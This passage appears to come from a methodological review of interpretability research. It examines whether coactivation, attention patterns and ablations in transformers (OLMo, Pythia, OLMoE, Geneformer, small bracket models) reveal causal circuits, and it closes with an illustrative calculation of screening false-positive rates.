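The poor result on digits is also hard to interpret, because it could come from the size of the network or from the way information was estimated. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that one edge rarely matters much in a larger network. But on digits they also switched to a faster estimate, which treats all the variables as Gaussian. That estimate had given reasonable results on the census data but erratic ones on the artificial data, where the relations are nonlinear.

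### Groups of heads that are active together

Xu tested whether attention heads that are active together form a circuit. The recordings described earlier contain one bit per head for each prompt, indicating how focused the head is. Xu used logistic regression to predict each head's bit from the bits of all the other heads. The resulting coupling between two heads measures the dependence that remains once the other heads are known. This is a pairwise Ising model, borrowed from physics. A clustering algorithm sorted the heads into groups with strong couplings, and Xu picked one group per experiment for a "closure test".

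In this test, Xu set the outputs of the group's heads to zero and did the same for five random groups of equal size. A group passed only if removing it raised the model's loss (the negative log probability of the correct token, in nats) and lowered both its accuracy and its logit for the correct token. At least one of these effects also had to be clearly outside the range of the random groups.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for random groups | Change in accuracy, points | Change in right token's logit |
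|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −0.75 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 in seven layers | +2.69 | +1.47 | – | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 in layers 0–1 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −17.4 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 in layers 0–3 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −6.8 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural, prompts with one kind of routing | 22 in eight layers | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.7 | −1.52 |
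| OLMoE, natural, other prompts | the same 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +1.2 | +0.24 |

Xu counts the first four tests as passes, the Pythia synthetic one only weakly, and the OLMoE test as a failure.

#### Five heads in one layer

The OLMo group in layer 0, the model's first layer, shows most clearly that a coupling need not be a link. All five heads in the group attend mostly to the current token. All ten couplings between them are positive and, on average, almost six times as strong as their couplings with outside heads. An analyst who read these couplings as links would draw ten false links, because heads in the same layer do not feed into one another.

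These heads' coactivation must come from shared input. The shared cause is probably the tokens themselves rather than token position, since Xu recorded the synthetic prompts at their last token. The couplings remained after adjusting for every other recorded head in the model, so this is a real case in which adjusting for many recorded variables failed to remove a common cause. This is expected because nothing recorded comes before layer 0, and the one-bit records of later heads are poor substitutes for the tokens.

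Removing the five heads raised the loss by 1.85 nats, slightly more than removing all 16 heads in the layer (1.78). So a group of heads can still matter to the model even if the apparent links between them come entirely from shared input. These heads may do similar work in parallel.

A closure test removes a whole group of heads and checks the output, so passing it is not evidence that the heads influence one another. In the three dense-model groups that span several layers, some heads could affect others, but Xu did not patch the links between them. "Circuit" here means a set of heads that jointly matter, which is a weaker claim than the usual meaning, a subgraph of causal links.

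#### How firm the four passes are

On the synthetic test, OLMo got only 20 of 2,000 prompts right even before the heads were removed, and 5 afterwards. Its initial loss of 9.47 nats means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 13,000. The heads can hardly be essential to a skill the model doesn't have, though removing them did make its predictions worse.

Five random groups are also very few. Even a group picked at random would do more damage than all five controls one time in six, so the synthetic results, at about two standard deviations from the controls, are suggestive at most. For the 25 heads in Pythia, the control groups also overlapped heavily. Xu took them from the same seven layers, which have 56 heads in all, and the general protocol excludes heads in the chosen group. That leaves 31 heads, so any two control groups shared at least 19 of their 25 heads.

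On natural text the gaps are much larger. OLMo's group was 36 standard deviations above its controls on loss, but Xu rightly points out that this is mainly because the five controls were nearly identical, and that loss rose less than in the synthetic test. However, Xu describes choosing controls from matching layers only for the synthetic tests, and both natural-text groups in the dense models are in the first few layers. If early heads tend to matter more than late ones, random heads from the whole model would seem less important than these groups, whatever their coactivation patterns.

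The selection also wasn't fully unsupervised. Xu had already labelled many heads by where they attend, for example to the previous token or the first one. The clustering itself didn't use these labels, but Xu chose the number of clusters that gave the best agreement with them, and scored a group higher as a candidate for removal if its labelled heads were of one kind. A control that removed random heads with the same labels would show whether coactivation adds information beyond the labels.

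#### The group that failed

OLMoE is the mixture-of-experts model, in which the choice of experts can itself be a common cause. On natural text, clusters from the pooled prompts barely agreed with the head labels (adjusted Rand index 0.006). Xu therefore sorted the 2,000 prompts into four sets by how the model routed them and repeated the clustering in each. In one set of 637 prompts, the agreement rose to 0.191. As a check, Xu split the prompts at random into four sets ten times. The best agreement from each split averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151.

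This is decent evidence that routing had hidden some structure, though ten random splits can't give a p-value below about 0.09. It is weaker evidence about the group Xu later removed, because the signal was agreement with labels and 20 of the group's 22 heads had no label. They were included because they were strongly coupled to one another.

Removing the 22 heads lowered the loss by 0.65 nats on the 637 prompts and by 1.25 nats on the rest. If the heads performed a function specific to the 637 prompts, removing them should have raised the loss on those prompts and left it unchanged on the rest. Xu concludes that the heads mostly contribute noise.

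The evidence against the group is more mixed than this suggests. On the 637 prompts, removing it lowered both the right token's logit and accuracy, which count as damage under Xu's own criteria. Accuracy fell no more than it did for random groups, but the logit fell about three standard deviations further than it did for them. The group still fails because removing it lowered the loss.

The measures can disagree because

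loss = log Σ exp(logits) − logit of the right token,

where the sum runs over all tokens. In OLMoE, the second term fell by 1.52 and the loss by 0.65, so the first term must have fallen by 2.17. The removal thus lowered the logits of other tokens even more. A model that is often confidently wrong can reduce its loss just by becoming less confident, and this may also be why removing random heads lowered the loss in every natural-text test.

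In Pythia on natural text, the correct token's logit fell by 3.00, but the loss barely changed. Xu attributes the small change in loss to later layers that partly rebuild what the group supplied, and recommends the logit as the primary measure. But lowering every token's logit by 3 would leave the predictions unchanged, so the drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the group matters.

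#### Attention patterns during training

Xu also removed groups of heads from versions of the models saved earlier in training. In Pythia after about a billion training tokens, the heads that would later attend to the previous token already did so at 74 times the rate for other positions, but removing them did no damage. In OLMo after two billion tokens, the heads that would later attend to the first token did not yet favour it, but removing them already lowered accuracy by about six standard deviations more than the controls. Judging the heads' roles by their attention patterns would therefore have overstated their importance in Pythia and understated it in OLMo.

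Xu used zero ablation in all these tests, so unnatural activations may account for some of the damage. One mixture-of-experts model is not enough to show that coactivation works worse in such models generally.

### Attention between genes

A biological example shows that a common cause can account for nearly all of a score's apparent success. Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity measurements from about 30 million single cells, with genes as its tokens. Some researchers take strong attention from one gene to another as a sign that one regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) checked this interpretation against laboratory experiments that suppress one gene at a time and record which other genes change their activity.

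The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a gene that changed scores higher than one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 280 suppressed genes, attention in layer 13 reached 0.704 and correlation between the genes' activity reached 0.703. But the variation in a gene's activity between cells, which does not depend on which gene was suppressed, reached 0.881 by itself. A model using three such properties of single genes reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004.

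Attention therefore seems to predict the experiments because both depend on properties of single genes. In a second cell type, attention predicted the experiments clearly better than correlation did (0.747 to 0.658), but adding it to the single-gene properties again barely improved the prediction (by 0.0001). Its advantage over correlation is thus not good evidence that it captures real regulation. Kendiukhov concludes that attention was only a better stand-in for the single-gene properties.

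The interventions in the same study are harder to trust. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory relations, then set groups of heads to zero:

| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 at random | 0.697 |

Only removing random heads had a significant effect. Removing all 18 heads in layer 14, or the MLP layers in layers 13 to 15, left the AUROC unchanged at 0.704. Kendiukhov takes this to mean that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones and that the useful signal is spread across the network.

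A simpler explanation may be that the AUROC after each removal was measured at the attention in layer 13. The starting value of 0.704 matches the score for that attention, and the study's supplement lists attention as the source of the edge scores in this experiment. If the later values also came from there, removing layer 14 or any of the three MLP layers would leave the AUROC exactly unchanged, because influence runs only forwards and these components all come after layer 13's attention. Each MLP layer follows the attention in its own layer.

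The comparison with random heads would have the same flaw. Agreement with the database is highest in the late layers, so many of the top heads probably come after layer 13. About 14 of 20 random heads would come before it. Removing the random heads could therefore do more damage just because it removed more of the components that layer 13 depends on.

Kendiukhov also checked that the interventions disturbed the network. Removing top-ranked heads changed the model's output scores 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads, which fits this explanation. The study is good evidence that attention between two genes adds little information about regulation beyond what single-gene properties provide, but it is poor evidence that the high-ranking heads have no causal role.

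### Two subcircuits with the same behaviour

The blog series that includes *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* used a network small enough to examine every candidate circuit. The network has two small hidden layers and computes the exclusive or of two bits. Each candidate, or subcircuit, keeps only some of the neurons and connections. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, and two of them, numbers 34 and 44, remained tied after tests with noisy inputs and with inputs far outside the usual range.

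"Observation" here means comparing only inputs and outputs, not recording activations as in the other studies. But the difficulty is the same as with the example networks, which more recordings could not distinguish.

Patching separated the two candidates, but only when applied to the neurons outside the subcircuit. The experiment treated a subcircuit's neurons as one component and swapped activations between clean and corrupted runs of the full network. When it swapped the subcircuit's own activations, several candidates scored perfectly on both restoring and disrupting the clean answer. If swapping the outside neurons' activations can also restore or disrupt the answer, the subcircuit has left out something that matters. Subcircuit 34 did best on both measures when the outside neurons were swapped.

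However, several versions of number 34 with the same neurons but different connections still had identical scores. This may have been unavoidable, because the patches replaced the activations of whole neurons, which these versions share. Telling them apart would have required altering single connections, as path patching does. The experiment also covered only one network and four inputs, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often patching solves it.

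### Prediction without a causal role

Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (*Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, 2024) dispute the assumption that only interventions can explain what a model does. They studied small transformers that classify strings of brackets and found that observational tools could predict the models' behavior on a new kind of string. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, 2025) report a larger version of the study with 270 models.

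The models could learn the task in two ways. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when the string is read from the left. The string "(())" satisfies both rules, while "())(" satisfies only the counting rule. Both rules classify all one million training strings correctly. Li and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 strings like "())(", on which the rules disagree. Most models fell into two clear clusters, one for each rule.

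To predict which rule a model had learned, Li and colleagues looked only at its attention on ordinary strings. At the end of a string, some heads consistently gave either more or less attention to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones so far than to other positions. They called a head "hierarchical" if this pattern separated the two kinds of position on at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings.

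Ablations showed that some kinds of hierarchical head suppressed the nesting rule, which contradicts the obvious explanation that these heads carry it out. In a second experiment, 79 small language models learned to turn statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to new sentences, but removing the heads involved did not change the models' behaviour.

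These results are evidence for the value of recordings, but not for reading them causally. They are in fact a good example of confounding, with models in place of prompts:

attention pattern ← training → rule

The same factors in training that lead a model to learn the nesting rule also tend to produce these heads. One such common cause is the number of layers, because one-layer models never learned the rule. Li and colleagues confirmed that attention patterns improve the prediction even when the training settings are known, so random differences between training runs must also contribute.

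Two variables with a common cause can be used to predict each other as long as that cause keeps operating in the same way. Stained fingers help an insurer predict disease because smoking causes both, but treating the stains would not prevent the disease. Similarly, a developer can reasonably use an attention pattern as a warning sign of which of several similar models will fail on unusual inputs, but the ablation results contradict the assumption that editing the heads would change the rule. The prediction might also fail for models trained differently, because the pattern and the rule need not occur together in them.

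Li and colleagues found that the effect of removing a head on ordinary strings was only weakly correlated with the effect on new strings. An ablation study on familiar data may therefore be a poor guide to what the same head does on other data.

Causal evidence can still be useful for prediction. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) identifies internal features that contribute causally to a model's answers on familiar inputs, then predicts whether the model will be right on unfamiliar inputs by checking whether the same mechanism is at work. It compares its methods with existing ones on five tasks. In their review of related work, Li and colleagues themselves credit such research with showing that causal features predict errors better than non-causal features. Whether causal or non-causal evidence predicts better probably depends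 on how closely the new inputs resemble the old ones.

### What a score is worth for screening

Xu and Venkatesh et al. both recommend using observational scores to choose what to test. How much this helps depends on how often a score picks out real links and how often it picks out pairs with no real link. None of these studies measured those rates for links between components, so the following numbers are invented.

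GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Suppose that 1% of them, about 95, have a real link, and that a score flags 90% of the real links and 10% of the other pairs. It then flags about 86 real links and 941 other pairs, or 1,027 in total. Only 8% of the flagged pairs are real, so publishing the list as a set of discoveries would be a serious mistake. But the analyst has about a ninth as many pairs to test and has lost only about 10 of the 95 real links.

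Other assumptions change the picture considerably:

| Real links among all pairs | Real links flagged | Other pairs flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged pairs that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 1,027 | 8% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 180 | 48% |
| 1% | 50% | 10% | 988 | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 1,711 | 50% |

When real causal links between components are rare, the false positive rate matters most. Shared causes keep that rate high, and using more prompts won't lower it. A threshold based on pairs of components that can't affect each other, such as attention heads in the same layer, could lower it.

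The interventions that follow are also sometimes wrong. If they confirm 90% of the real links on the list and 5% of the other pairs, the analyst ends up with about 77 real links and 47 false ones, so 62% of the confirmed links are real. The same test on all 9,504 pairs would confirm about 86 real links and 470 false ones, so 15% would be real. Screening therefore raises the share of confirmed links that are real, as well as reducing the work, provided that the score and the intervention don't tend to be wrong about the same pairs.

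The ninefold saving applies to tests that handle one pair at a time, such as path patching. It largely disappears if the analyst patches whole heads, because a single run then shows the effect on every later head. The 1,027 flagged pairs average about eight for each of the 132 heads outside the last layer, so nearly all of those heads would still need patching. The analyst might as well skip the screening and record every effect.

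Screening also leaves the analyst unsure how many links it missed. In the first example, about 10 real links remain among the 8,477 pairs that the score didn't flag. If the analyst tested 300 of these pairs at random and found no links, the usual 95% confidence limit would still allow links in up to 1% of the unflagged pairs, or about 85 links, nearly as many as the score found.
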